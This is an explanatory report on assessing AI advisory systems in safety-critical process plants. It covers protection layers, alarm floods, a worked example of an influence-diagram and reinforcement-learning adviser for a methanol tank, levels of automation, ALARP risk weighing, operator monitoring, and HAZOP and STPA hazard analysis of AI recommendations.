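# Assessing AI advisory systems in safety-critical plants: trust, transparency and accountability

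## How AI advice reaches a control room

A small crew runs a chemical works, refinery or power station from a control room, mostly through screens. Some plants are starting to add an AI advisory system to those screens. It recommends a diagnosis or an action to a person, who decides whether to act on it. The plant already has automatic controllers, alarms, trips and relief valves, and the value of the advice depends a good deal on how it fits in with them.

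The person at the console is the operator. O*NET's *Chemical Plant and System Operators*, an entry in a US database of occupations, ranks watching instruments and listening for warning signals first among the job's tasks, followed closely by regulating or shutting down equipment in an emergency. Between emergencies, a control system makes most of the adjustments. It compares a measurement, such as tank pressure, with a set point (the value the measurement should hold) and moves a valve to reduce the difference. The operator supervises many of these control loops at once, changes their set points, and switches a loop from automatic to manual when it stops working properly.

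### Protection layers

Plant designers assume that the control system will sometimes fail, so they back it up with further safeguards. If a control valve sticks and the pressure in a vessel climbs, an alarm sounds and the operator has some minutes to act. If the pressure keeps rising, the safety instrumented system, an independent automatic system, shuts the process down. If that also fails, the pressure itself opens a relief valve, and a containment wall catches any liquid that escapes. Each separate safeguard that can stop a deviation from becoming an accident is called a protection layer. ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems*, a supplier's introduction, lists the layers in this order, ending with the emergency response of the plant and the community.

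Engineers measure a layer's strength by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when the plant needs it. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives typical figures. A plant company may not claim that an ordinary control system fails less often than once in 100,000 hours (about eleven years). In a well-designed system, the operator typically fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten. HSE accepts one in a hundred at best, and only where the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps reviewing them.

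If the automatic shutdown behind the operator fails once in a hundred demands, multiplying the three figures implies that a deviation will get past every safeguard about once in 11,000 years. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, which is why HSE asks for separate equipment, separate utilities and different technologies in different layers. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2019) describes a plant where the safeguards were no longer independent. The pressure control was in manual so that the operator could push a slurry through the pipes before it solidified, the high-pressure interlock was in bypass, and staff had disabled the relief valves because they leaked. The same habit of keeping production moving had defeated all of these nominally separate safeguards, and the accident cost tens of millions of dollars.

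An advisory system is part of the operator's layer. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* divides that layer into a sensor, an alarm, the operator's response, and the equipment that carries out the response. Advice enters between the alarm and the response. It can raise or lower the operator's failure rate of one in ten, but it adds no new layer. If the advisory system reads the same sensor as the alarm, a fault in that sensor corrupts both. The British rules also limit how much credit a plant company can claim for better responses. If a company claims that an alarm and its operator cut a risk by more than a factor of ten, HSE treats the combination as a safety instrumented system, which must meet a stricter standard.

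### Why operators want help

According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, every alarm should have a defined response and should sound early enough for the operator to carry it out. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) turns this into numerical targets for large plants with a central control room. Each console should average about one alarm every ten minutes, because an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the measurement start to recover. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is an alarm flood, which the operator can no longer manage. Only about 5% of alarms should carry the highest priority.

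The usual example of an alarm flood is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. HSE describes a barrage of alarms throughout the five hours before it. According to HSE's 1997 investigation report, the two operators had 275 alarms to recognise, acknowledge and act on in the final eleven minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if the two had shared them equally, each would have had 125 alarms in ten minutes, more than twelve times the rate at which a flood begins. Meanwhile, the plant was pumping liquid hydrocarbons into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, and the control system showed that valve as open. To discover this, somebody had to notice, while acknowledging alarms, that several readings could not all be true.

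The usual remedy is fewer and better alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests starting with the "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. A plant with a poor alarm system should probably do this whatever else it buys. But even with a clean alarm list, the operator still has to work out which fault lies behind a genuine upset, and advisory systems are meant to help with that.

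### Kinds of advisory system

The simplest AI advisory system is the anomaly detector. It compares the plant's measurements with a statistical model of normal operation, usually learned from past data, and flags departures. A conventional alarm sounds when one measurement crosses a limit, whereas a detector can respond to an unusual combination of measurements that are each within limits. The operator still has to find the cause and choose the response. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in six other countries, lists early warning of equipment faults among the uses of AI in supervisory control. It also warns that false alarms from AI distract operators and add to their mental load, so a bad detector would worsen the alarm overload it was meant to reduce.

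Other systems recommend an action or a set point, such as switching a loop to manual or opening a valve to 40%. They take over more of the operator's reasoning, since a recommendation depends on a diagnosis, a forecast and a judgement about which outcome is worst. Their errors can also reach the plant more directly, because the operator can type a wrong set point straight into the controls, whereas a wrong anomaly flag leads to an investigation first.

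An operator asks a language-model assistant a question in ordinary words, and the software searches the plant's procedures and composes an answer. In December 2025 CISA described language models as being used mostly in plants' business networks, where any control-system data they used was exported to them. Most of the AI used nearer the equipment consisted of predictive models. Developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, so the same question can produce different answers on different days. HSE reports that good practice for safety-related alarms is a written response that is "simple, obvious and invariant". An assistant that opens the right page of the procedure meets that standard more easily than one that rewrites the page, and the operator can check its answer by reading the original.

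All of these systems are advisory, meaning that nothing happens until a person acts. In automatic control, the software itself moves the valve. AI can do this too. CISA notes that some modern controllers run small pre-trained models to keep equipment in a safe state, and it describes software agents that initiate actions on their own. The same algorithm can serve either purpose. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes two designs that railway companies are considering. In one, AI detects a disruption, reschedules the trains and executes the new plan while supervisors adjust its parameters. In the other, it only proposes and checks options for a dispatcher. A system can be advisory even if the person gives its proposals little thought, but when someone confirms every proposal within a second, the result is close to automatic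 control.

### A worked example: nitrogen in a methanol tank

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) describe a system that recommends actions, in enough detail to follow a single piece of advice from sensor to screen. They built it for a simulated plant that makes 10,000 kilograms of formaldehyde solution an hour from methanol and air. The simulator has 80 alarms, plus some irrelevant ones like those real operators put up with.

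The methanol sits in a tank under nitrogen gas. As a pump draws liquid out, nitrogen flows in to fill the space, normally at 3.9 to 4 cubic metres an hour under automatic control. In the first test scenario the automatic control fails and the nitrogen flow drops, so the pressure in the tank falls. Low pressure can make the tank collapse inwards, an implosion. High pressure can burst it, which the paper calls an explosion. (One passage of the paper attaches the low-pressure limit to explosion, which is a slip.)

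The core of the advisory system is an influence diagram, a map of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Its nodes stand for measurements, possible faults, the operator's options and the possible consequences, and its arrows show which of these affects which. A table at each node gives the probability of every value, given the values of the nodes that feed it. Mietkiewicz and colleagues filled many of these tables from physics instead of from plant records. For the tank pressure they used the gas law,

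P = nRT / V

where n is the amount of nitrogen, R a constant, T the temperature and V the volume that the gas fills. The diagram works with ranges of values, so they sampled 25 values within each range of gas mass and volume, calculated the pressure for them, and counted how often the result fell in each pressure range. An engineer can inspect a table made in this way and argue with it.

**Finding the fault.** The software looks for readings that do not belong together. It calculates

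conf(ε) = log [ P(ε₁) × P(ε₂) × … × P(εₙ) / P(ε) ]

where ε₁ to εₙ are the individual readings and P(ε) is the probability of seeing all of them at once. A result above zero means that the combination is rarer than it would be if the readings had nothing to do with one another, and the software flags a conflict. Some invented numbers show how this works. Say the control is on automatic 90% of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 5% of the time, nearly always when somebody has switched to manual. Unrelated readings would coincide 4.5% of the time. If "automatic" and "low flow" in fact coincide only 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 45 and its logarithm is positive.

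The software then tests whether a fault could explain the conflict. Suppose that the control valve is faulty 0.2% of the time, and that automatic control, low flow and a faulty valve occur together 0.09% of the time. Adding the fault to the readings reduces the ratio to 0.1, so the logarithm becomes negative and the conflict disappears. Although the fault was unlikely beforehand, it explains the readings, and the software reports it as the diagnosis. The Milford Haven operators had no time for this kind of cross-checking. However, the method can only find faults that somebody has included in the diagram.

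**Choosing the action.** With the fault identified, the software compares the operator's options by their expected utility, an average of how good or bad the outcomes are, weighted by how likely they are:

EU(a) = Σⱼ U(a, hⱼ) × P(hⱼ | ε)

Here a is an action, the hⱼ are the possible outcomes, U is a score for each outcome (in this system, a cost in money) and P(hⱼ | ε) is the probability of an outcome given the evidence. In the tank model the action also changes the probabilities, since more nitrogen makes a collapse less likely and a burst more likely. If, again with invented numbers, either kind of tank failure scores −100 and no failure scores 0, then leaving the valve on automatic with a 30% chance of collapse has an expected utility of −30. A very high flow with a 10% chance of a burst has an expected utility of −10, and a moderate manual flow with a 1% chance each of collapse and burst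 has the highest of the three, at −2.

The real diagram makes this comparison over ten one-minute steps, using the pressure predicted for each minute in the calculation for the next, so it can warn of trouble up to ten minutes ahead. In the nitrogen scenario, the best option is to switch off automatic control and set the flow by hand to between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour.

An operator has to enter a single value, and 4 to 7 is a wide range. A finer diagram would narrow it, but its tables would soon grow too large to compute in time. The number comes instead from a reinforcement-learning agent, a neural network that has learned by trial and error which settings earn the best score. A companion paper, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), defines the score as the negative of the total distance between the measurements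 and their set points, so the agent learns to bring the process back to normal and keep it there. For the nitrogen flow, it recommends 5.6.

Nobody can tell from the network why it produced 5.6, and the score used to train it contains no term for a wrecked tank. Mietkiewicz and colleagues therefore show the operator the agent's value only if it lies within the diagram's range. If the agent had produced 8, the diagram's range of 4 to 7 would have taken precedence. This rule protects against an erratic agent but not against an error in the diagram. If the diagnosis had been wrong, and the range with it, 5.6 would still have passed the check.

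The operator sees the AI's advice in one quarter of a support screen, beside the alarm list, the written procedures and a graph of production. The advice lists the fault, its possible consequences and the recommended steps. The operator then either switches the valve to manual and enters the flow, or takes a different action.

In another scenario from the same paper, the advice changes. This time the main nitrogen supply has failed, but the readings at first look the same, and the diagram again indicates a faulty control valve. Ten seconds later the flow is still low and the conflict has returned, so the diagnosis changes to a failed supply. The system now advises switching to the backup, which takes two minutes to start, and slowing the pump meanwhile so that the pressure falls less quickly. The mistake did little harm in the simulator, but the operator was shown a confident, wrong diagnosis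 for ten seconds.

### Trust, reliance, transparency and accountability

People often confuse trust, reliance, transparency and accountability when they discuss systems like this one. Trust is the operator's attitude towards the advisory system. Reliance is what the operator does with its advice, and it is appropriate when the operator follows correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Transparency means giving a person the information they need about the system. Accountability means having to explain an outcome, and facing blame, sanctions or the duty to repair it.

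In the tank example, an operator's trust in the system can differ from their reliance on it. One operator may doubt the figure of 5.6 but enter it anyway, because the pressure is falling and there is no time to work out a better one. A questionnaire would record low trust, while the plant's log would record full reliance. Another operator may trust the system because of its long good record and act at once on its mistaken valve diagnosis. That trust could be reasonable, but the reliance would still be inappropriate on this occasion. Neither case settles whether the system deserves trust. Trustworthiness, as Mussi and colleagues use the word, covers properties of the system and its design, such as safety, robustness and explainability, and an assessor has to test for those separately. Overall performance is not a complete measure either. In the trial of the formaldehyde system, the group with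 advice did better overall but scored lower on one measure of situation awareness, which is knowing what the plant is doing, what that means and what will happen next.

More information would help some of these people and not others. The operator can use the name of the suspected fault and the permitted range. The engineer who approves the system needs the probability tables, which would be useless on a console during an upset. A clear explanation can also be wrong. "Low flow on automatic, so the valve has failed" is easy to follow, but it was incorrect in the second of those scenarios.

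Even full disclosure about an AI system's advice would not settle who is accountable for an accident. Suppose the tank collapses after an operator has entered the recommended flow. The log shows who entered it. It may also show that the supplier's table produced a bad range, and that the plant company installed the system knowing that operators would have only minutes to question it. Even with every fact about the advice available, people would still have to decide whether the operator, the supplier or the plant company must answer for the collapse.

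## Deciding whether to deploy the system and what it may advise on

The plant company must first decide whether its operators should get AI advice at all. This is easier to decide as a series of smaller questions: whether a conventional tool would do, what the system may advise on, how much authority it gets, who bears the added risk, and whether anyone consulted those people.

CISA and eight partner agencies cover much of this topic in their voluntary December 2025 guidance. Contributors included several security suppliers and at least one refinery operator, BP.

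### Would a conventional tool do?

CISA asks companies to check whether an established capability meets their need before they pursue a more complex AI system. They should compare the options on security, performance, complexity, cost and effect on safety, and consider whether they have the capacity to maintain the system. In its announcement, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025), one of the partners, advised integrating AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

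CISA gives the example of a hypothetical company that wants to predict generator failures. Before it buys anything, it writes down its targets: 30 days' warning of a failure, 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs, and few false alarms. Control-room advice needs targets too, but they are harder to set because serious upsets are rare, and a plant might wait years for enough of them to measure.

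For an operator swamped by alarms, the obvious conventional tools are a filtered alarm list and better procedures. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, compared both with AI advice on the simulated formaldehyde plant. Their 92 volunteers were mostly chemical engineering students. The first group had neither tool, and the second had an alarm system that filtered out less critical alarms. The third also had its procedures on screen instead of on paper, and the fourth had all of this plus the AI's advice. Amazu and colleagues then estimated each group's chance of success with two statistical models, a Bayesian network (a map of probabilities, like the core of the advisory system) and a logistic regression (a weighted sum of factors). In the easiest upset every group had a chance of at least 94%. The other two upsets separated them:

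| Support | Nitrogen supply fails: network | Nitrogen supply fails: regression | Alarm flood: network | Alarm flood: regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 79% | 22% | 31% |
| Filtered alarms | 87% | 84% | 52% | 38% |
| Filtered alarms, on-screen procedures | 86% | 87% | 36% | 43% |
| Filtered alarms, on-screen procedures, AI advice | 91% | 89% | 31% | 45% |

When the nitrogen supply failed, filtering the alarms produced about half of the improvement or more, and the AI added a few points. In the alarm flood, where operators most need help, the models rank different groups first. The regression's ranking probably deserves less weight because the regression treats the group number as a quantity from one to four with a single coefficient, which pushes its estimates towards a steady rise or fall across the groups. A direct comparison of error rates in the flood also favours the simpler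 tool. Filtering the alarms reduced errors significantly, while adding AI advice to on-screen procedures made no significant difference. With about twenty people in each group, the trial may have been too small to detect a modest effect, and the advice did make people react faster in the two simpler upsets. Still, these results are some evidence for the order CISA sets out.

Software with hand-written rules is another established option. Abbas and colleagues describe a trial in which a support system helped 32 graduate students identify the right procedure for abnormal conditions in a nuclear plant, with 25% fewer errors and in 25% less time. Mietkiewicz and colleagues class that system as rule-based, and object that fixed rules are hard to apply in uncertain situations. This is a fair argument for AI where several faults can produce the same readings, as in the methanol tank, but a weak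 one where a short list of symptoms identifies the fault.

### What the system may advise on

If the company still wants AI, it should write down which equipment and which kinds of upset the advice may cover. Mietkiewicz and colleagues modelled the physics of the methanol tank but judged a model of the entire process infeasible within their project. For the reactor, they built a smaller model that covers only a failed temperature control in the heat-recovery section. Its advice on any other reactor fault would have no basis, and an operator could not tell this from the suggestion box, which is the same for both models.

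The decision also depends on how much time people have to check the advice. Advice on when to service a pump can go through management of change, the formal review that a hazardous plant must complete before altering equipment, procedures or software. CISA suggests this route for the more passive systems. The review gives engineers days to find a mistake, but during an upset only the operator can check the advice.

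CISA's strongest warning is about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and a language model can invent a plausible but false answer. CISA's concern about invented answers is that operators will act on wrong information, so it covers advice too, even though a supplier could argue that the warning does not apply to an assistant that opens the right page of a procedure, since that assistant makes no decision. A cautious company would let the assistant find and display approved text during an upset, but not compose instructions.

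There is a reasonable case for going further. An adviser that makes mistakes could still improve on the operator's usual failure rate of one in ten. CISA's December 2025 objection also rests on reliability, which suppliers can improve and plant companies can measure, so it need not hold for every later model. Abbas and colleagues propose wider uses for their own system, which contains no language model. It could act as a co-pilot for experienced operators in alarm floods, check an operator's actions against expert practice, and carry out the recovery itself once the operator agrees. They base these proposals on interviews with operators, industry experts and decision-makers.

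Amazu and colleagues also concede that real plants can be more complex than their simulator, which makes it difficult to use the system there directly. Their evidence comes from 47 volunteers, and they found no clear benefit from the advice during the alarm flood. This evidence justifies a trial in a company's training simulator, but hardly justifies putting the system on a working console.

### How much authority it gets

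In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, drew up a scale of ten levels of automation. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated it in 2000. Applied to the failed nitrogen control, it runs as follows:

| Level | What the software does | In the nitrogen example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator works from gauges and alarms |
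| 2–3 | Offers all the options, or a few | Lists manual control, the backup supply and a slower pump |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Shows 5.6 cubic metres an hour, which the operator enters |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Sets the flow to 5.6 once the operator presses a button |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes it in time | Sets the flow to 5.6 after 30 seconds without an objection |
| 7–10 | Acts by itself, and tells the person less and less | Sets the flow and perhaps reports it afterwards |

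Parasuraman and colleagues also distinguished four functions that can be automated to different levels: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The formaldehyde system automates most of the analysis, is at level 4 for choosing an action, and leaves the operator to carry it out. A supplier's assurance of a "human in the loop" therefore means little until the supplier specifies the function and its level of automation.

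At level 4, an operator has to switch the valve to manual and type in a number, so they see the valve's display and may notice that something is wrong. Level 5 removes that opportunity by replacing these steps with a single approval button. Abbas and colleagues propose an extended system that can work at level 5, mainly because they argue that the software can adjust the reactor controls faster than a person can.

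At level 6, the system acts unless the operator vetoes its proposal in time. The Milford Haven operators faced an alarm every 2.4 seconds, so a 30-second veto period would have contained about twelve other alarms. An operator who doesn't object in those conditions may never have seen the proposal, so the system is no longer advisory. A level 5 system, which waits for approval, would let the tank collapse if the operator was busy while the pressure fell, but preventing that is already the job of the safety instrumented system. Other software that acts without approval should also have to meet the standards for automatic systems, whether or not it has a veto button.

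CISA does not use the ten levels, but it recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Level 5 is compatible with this advice, but level 6 fits it poorly. A company can also enforce its choice through the design of its network. CISA prefers designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system without giving it standing access to the control network. This prevents a software update from turning recommendations into actions unnoticed.

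### Who bears the added risk

Bad advice can hurt people who never see it. In the reactor scenario, a field operator goes out to repair the cooling system while the control-room operator tries to stop the reactor from overheating. If the advice is wrong, the field operator is probably closest to the danger, and people living near the plant may also be at risk.

British law requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". *ALARP "at a glance"*, from the regulator HSE, takes its definition from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The test therefore requires some precautions that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject because they cost more than they are worth. Companies running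 sites with major hazards must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents, a duty that HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* treats as equivalent to this test.

There is no formula for gross disproportion, but HSE reports some rules of thumb from its nuclear inspectors. Under these, a cost is grossly disproportionate if it is more than three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public, or ten times for high ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that an advisory system costs £60,000 a year and prevents £20,000 a year of damage to the plant. According to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, the company should subtract the savings from the cost, leaving a net sacrifice of £40,000. If the deaths and injuries avoided are valued at £16,000 a year, the sacrifice is 2.5 times the benefit. By these rules the company should buy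 the system to protect its workers, but could decline if the only risk were a low one to the public.

The test also applies to precautions around the system, such as operator training or the check on the neural network's number. Where a technology is too new to have its own good practice, HSE expects companies to follow existing good practice where it applies and then look for further measures. Companies cannot rely on a cost-benefit analysis alone or use it to undermine existing standards. For example, a company could not abandon its alarm reviews because the AI had made them look like poor value.

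The test has critics on the workers' side. ETUI-REHS, a research institute of the European trade unions, cites a British case in which two workers died when the tower they were moving touched electric cables. The courts acquitted the employer, who had done what was "reasonably practicable". The institute believes this standard falls far short of the minimum rules in European law.

In *Weighing Risks and Benefits*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) contrasts two ways of weighing benefits and risks across people. Conventional risk analysis accepts an option if its total benefits outweigh its total risks, even if they fall on different people. The ethics of clinical trials is much stricter and requires the benefits to each person to outweigh the risks to that person. Hansson thinks fields use different methods more because of tradition and social relations than because of any explicit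 justification. An advisory system that saves the plant company a great deal but slightly increases the danger to field operators could pass the first test and fail the second. The British test favours safety, and HSE asks companies to consider the level of individual risk, but a benefit to one person can still offset a risk to another.

Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, accepts that a strict right to have no risks imposed on oneself would drastically restrict everyone's freedom, but denies that imposing risks is therefore unobjectionable. The right could be limited to risks above some small probability, but according to the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics*, nobody has proposed a credible way to derive that threshold. A plant company can use Hansson's distinction without settling these theoretical questions. It can weigh the risks and benefits separately for control-room operators, field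 operators and neighbours, and change the system if a group bears risks without benefiting. In the reactor scenario, that might mean keeping the field operator away until the temperature is stable.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, adds a reason to take outsiders' doubts seriously. Experts make mistakes, and for people who have to rely on them, the chance that they are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. He also argues that a harm can matter even if it is too small to detect. His examples are toxic chemicals, but the point applies to advice. If a bad system doubled the operator's failure rate, the estimate of one unchecked deviation in 11,000 years would become one in 5,500, a difference that could not be detected from any plant's accident record.

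### The price of an explosion

The formaldehyde system takes into account the cost of a tank explosion, which Mietkiewicz and colleagues put at about 1 million US dollars, citing a textbook on loss prevention. The researchers therefore chose the figure themselves, which is acceptable for a demonstration. They mention no deaths or injuries when explaining it, so it probably covers only damage and lost business. HSE's example of obviously proportionate spending is £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. If software used a cost of 1 million dollars for that explosion, it would count the same spending as wasteful.

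The figure does not affect every recommendation. If the software compares only a burst tank with a collapsed one, multiplying both costs by ten leaves the advice unchanged, though the ratio between them still matters. The absolute price becomes important once the cost of stopping production is also in the comparison. Suppose that a shutdown costs S, and that continuing carries a probability p of an explosion costing L. Software that minimises the expected cost recommends a shutdown when

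p × L > S, that is, when p > S / L

With an invented shutdown cost of 50,000 dollars and an explosion cost of 1 million, the software recommends stopping only when the chance of an explosion exceeds 5%. If the company also counts two deaths at 10 million each, the loss L rises to 21 million and the threshold falls to 0.24%. Giving the deaths triple weight, in the spirit of HSE's rule of thumb for workers, lowers it to 0.08%. An operator who reads "continue" at a 3% risk cannot know that the advice depends on the costs the company assumed.

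The plant company should therefore set these figures itself and record who approved them. HSE expects companies to vary the assumptions in a cost-benefit analysis to see whether the result changes. Engineers can do the same here by rerunning the scenarios with the figure for an explosion multiplied by ten and by a hundred. If the recommendations stay the same, the exact figure matters little. The company could instead leave deaths out of the figures and forbid any recommendation that carries a probability of explosion above a stated limit. Somebody would still have to choose the limit, but workers and neighbours can dispute a limit more easily than a table of utilities.

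### Monitoring the operators

The extended system also monitors the operator. Abbas and colleagues trained a model on logs of the process, the alarms and the operator's actions at the screen to predict when a person was about to fail. It was 95.8% accurate in the alarm flood, and they report that it could forecast failures well in advance. The safety argument is that if the software can detect that an operator is losing control of an upset, somebody can send help or slow the process down.

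In the trials, volunteers also wore eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch that recorded their pulse, skin conductance and temperature. Amazu and colleagues acknowledge that such devices can seem intrusive and do not suit daily work, so they tried to predict errors from the logs alone. Their better model caught 78% of errors and wrongly flagged about 6% of successful runs. However, it used totals from the whole run, such as the number of alarms, so these figures do not show that it could give a warning in time to help.

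Errors were also common in that trial, at 28% of runs, and a warning is less likely to be correct where errors are rarer. In 1,000 upsets at a plant where operators fail one time in ten, HSE's typical figure, the model would give 78 correct warnings and about 53 false ones if its accuracy stayed the same. At a very well-run plant, where operators fail one time in a hundred, it would give 8 correct warnings and about 58 false ones, so most of the operators it flagged would have coped. A false warning does little harm if it only brings a colleague to the console, but it could do an operator serious harm if it went into a personnel file.

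Using the predictions for discipline would also be unfair because the strongest predictors, the number of alarms and the type of upset, reflect the state of the plant at least as much as the operator's skill. Amazu and colleagues suggest that opening many procedures can be a sign of poor situation awareness. Operators who knew that their employer counted this against them might stop looking things up, which could make the plant less safe.

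Using logs instead of wearables removes the physical intrusion but still raises privacy concerns. The records remain after a shift ends, and unlike the volunteers, who consented, operators may not feel free to refuse. Plants already keep many of these records, and CISA wants companies to log the AI's inputs and outputs so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. A company therefore needs to decide who may use the records and for what. Abbas and colleagues consider sending the predictions to supervisors and warn that disclosing an operator's state raises ethical issues. A company could reasonably start by showing the warnings only to the operator, deleting them after a short period unless there is an incident, and committing in writing not to use them for discipline.

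### Who was consulted

Such rules will have more authority if operators help to write them. Designers also need operators' knowledge. CISA notes that plant data often lacks the unusual cases that matter for safety, and that capturing them takes operators' expertise. It recommends regular reviews that include operators. Its list of key people for governing AI consists of senior leaders, technical experts and cybersecurity teams, with suppliers where necessary. The list does not name field operators separately or mention neighbours.

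The law requires some consultation, but the company decides when to do it. Operators and field staff can influence the system's scope, its level of authority, the value placed on avoiding an explosion and the use of the logs only while these are undecided, usually before the company signs a contract. Neighbours can say which risks they find hardest to accept, even if they cannot judge a probability table. HSE recognises that decisions about high hazards may have to take account of how the public feel about the risk.

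## Finding how advice could contribute to an accident

Once a plant company has settled what the system may advise on, its safety engineers have to work out how that advice could contribute to an accident. They already do this for pumps and valves, and their methods need only small changes to work on recommendations. Two of the methods list what could go wrong, and two more estimate how often it would happen.

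### Guide words for a recommendation

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a series of meetings in which people from several disciplines go through a design part by part. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the international standard for the method, has the team look for deviations from the design intent using a list of guide words. For example, "more" combined with "pressure" gives high pressure, and the team discusses what could cause it and what would follow. The standard also includes guide words for time and sequence, and an example that applies the method to a written procedure. These are relevant to advisory systems because a recommendation is more like a step in a procedure than a piece of equipment.

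*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) adapts the method to machine learning. Each function of the system goes on the list of things to examine, and so does each flow of data between functions. The advice that passes from the software to the operator is one such flow. In the nitrogen example, its intent is to tell the operator, in time, to switch the methanol tank's nitrogen valve to manual and set the flow to 5.6 cubic metres an hour. Five guide words give the following, if the plant has a second tank next to the first:

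| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No advice appears while the pressure falls | The fault is missing from the influence diagram | The operator reads the empty box as an all-clear |
| Late | Advice appears when there is little time left | The data link is slow or frozen | The operator acts, but the pressure has passed its limit |
| Wrong direction | The system advises less nitrogen | The pressure sensor has stuck at a high value | The operator makes the tank collapse sooner |
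| Too much | The flow is above the safe range | The diagram has the wrong tank volume | The tank bursts |
| Right action, wrong unit | The flow is correct but the advice names the second tank | Somebody mislabelled a sensor during a modification | One tank stays in trouble and the operator upsets the other |

The table shows that the existing check on the neural network covers little. The check hides the network's number if it falls outside the diagram's range, so it stops "too much" only when the network is wrong and the diagram is right. It does nothing about late advice or advice for the wrong tank. A time stamp on the recommendation would help with late advice, and displaying the tank's name and current pressure beside the number would help with advice for the wrong tank.

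An operator can also act on the wrong tank even when the advice is correct. *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore safety regulator, NOPSEMA, lists performing the right action on the wrong object among the slips people make when they act with little conscious thought. This slip is possible in the formaldehyde simulator because the suggestion box and the valve controls are on different screens.

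The team should also consider outcomes less severe than the worst one. Amazu and colleagues rank five outcomes of a nitrogen failure, from least to most severe: a safe state, traces of air in the tank, a larger amount of air, a plant shutdown and an implosion. According to Abbas and colleagues, air in the methanol tank can form a flammable atmosphere. Late advice could therefore prevent an implosion but still leave the tank in a dangerous state while the screen shows normal pressure.

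The quality of a HAZOP depends heavily on who takes part. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) points out that there is no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field, and that results become questionable when the boundary of the study is vague. A team of process engineers may not know that a model can freeze, or that it was never trained on a certain fault. The company should insist that the supplier send somebody who knows how the model can fail.

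### Unsafe control actions in the nitrogen case

Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that accidents can come from component failures, but also from unsafe interactions between components that all work as designed. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) covers both. Analysts first name the losses and hazards they want to avoid, then draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. They then look for commands that could be unsafe and work out how each might come about. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides unsafe control actions into four kinds: a controller doesn't give a command that safety requires, gives one that causes a hazard, gives a command too early, too late or out of order, or stops a command too soon or applies it too long.

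A controller, whether software or a person, acts on a process model, its picture of the state of the plant. Accidents often occur when the process model is wrong, according to Thomas (2013) in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis STPA*. In the nitrogen case, only the operator's commands reach the valve, so the analysis can begin with the command to set the flow by hand and treat the advice as one possible reason that command is unsafe.

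The operator may not give a command when one is needed. For example, if automatic control of a valve fails, the operator may still leave the valve on automatic because the advisory system shows no suggestion and has usually been right.

The operator may also give the command when it does not help. If the main nitrogen supply has failed, opening the valve by hand brings in no gas. The formaldehyde system gave this advice for ten seconds before it corrected its diagnosis. An operator who acted at once and then turned to another alarm would believe that the tank was recovering.

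Timing matters most with the slow-starting backup supply, because the pump has to run slowly until the nitrogen arrives. If the operator switches to the backup and immediately returns the pump to full speed, both actions are part of the recovery, but the second comes too early.

The last kind of unsafe action is the least obvious here. The normal flow of about 4 cubic metres an hour presumably fills the space left by the outgoing methanol, while 5.6 brings the pressure back up. If the operator leaves the flow at 5.6, the pressure will keep rising towards the opposite limit, even though the advice was correct, the operator followed it and the valve worked. The system revises its advice as conditions change, and Abbas and colleagues made the acknowledgement box blink when this happens, but an operator who considers the problem solved may not be looking at it.

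After listing the unsafe actions, the analysts ask why a person would take them. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists the usual causes: poor feedback, a wrong mental model of the system, and errors in outside information such as procedures and instructions. Operators can normally catch an error in one of these sources by comparing it with the others. For example, an operator with a mistaken idea of the system may notice that the procedure doesn't fit. AI advice affects all three sources at once because it summarises the readings, suggests an explanation and gives the instruction. A single wrong diagnosis can therefore make the feedback, the operator's mental model and the instructions agree with each other even though they are wrong.

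Each unsafe action then becomes a requirement of the form "the controller shall" or "the controller shall not". Here, one requirement might be that the system shall recommend returning to normal flow when the pressure has recovered, and shall sound a tone if the operator does not respond. Another might be that it shall display "no diagnosis" instead of leaving the box empty when it detects a conflict it cannot explain.

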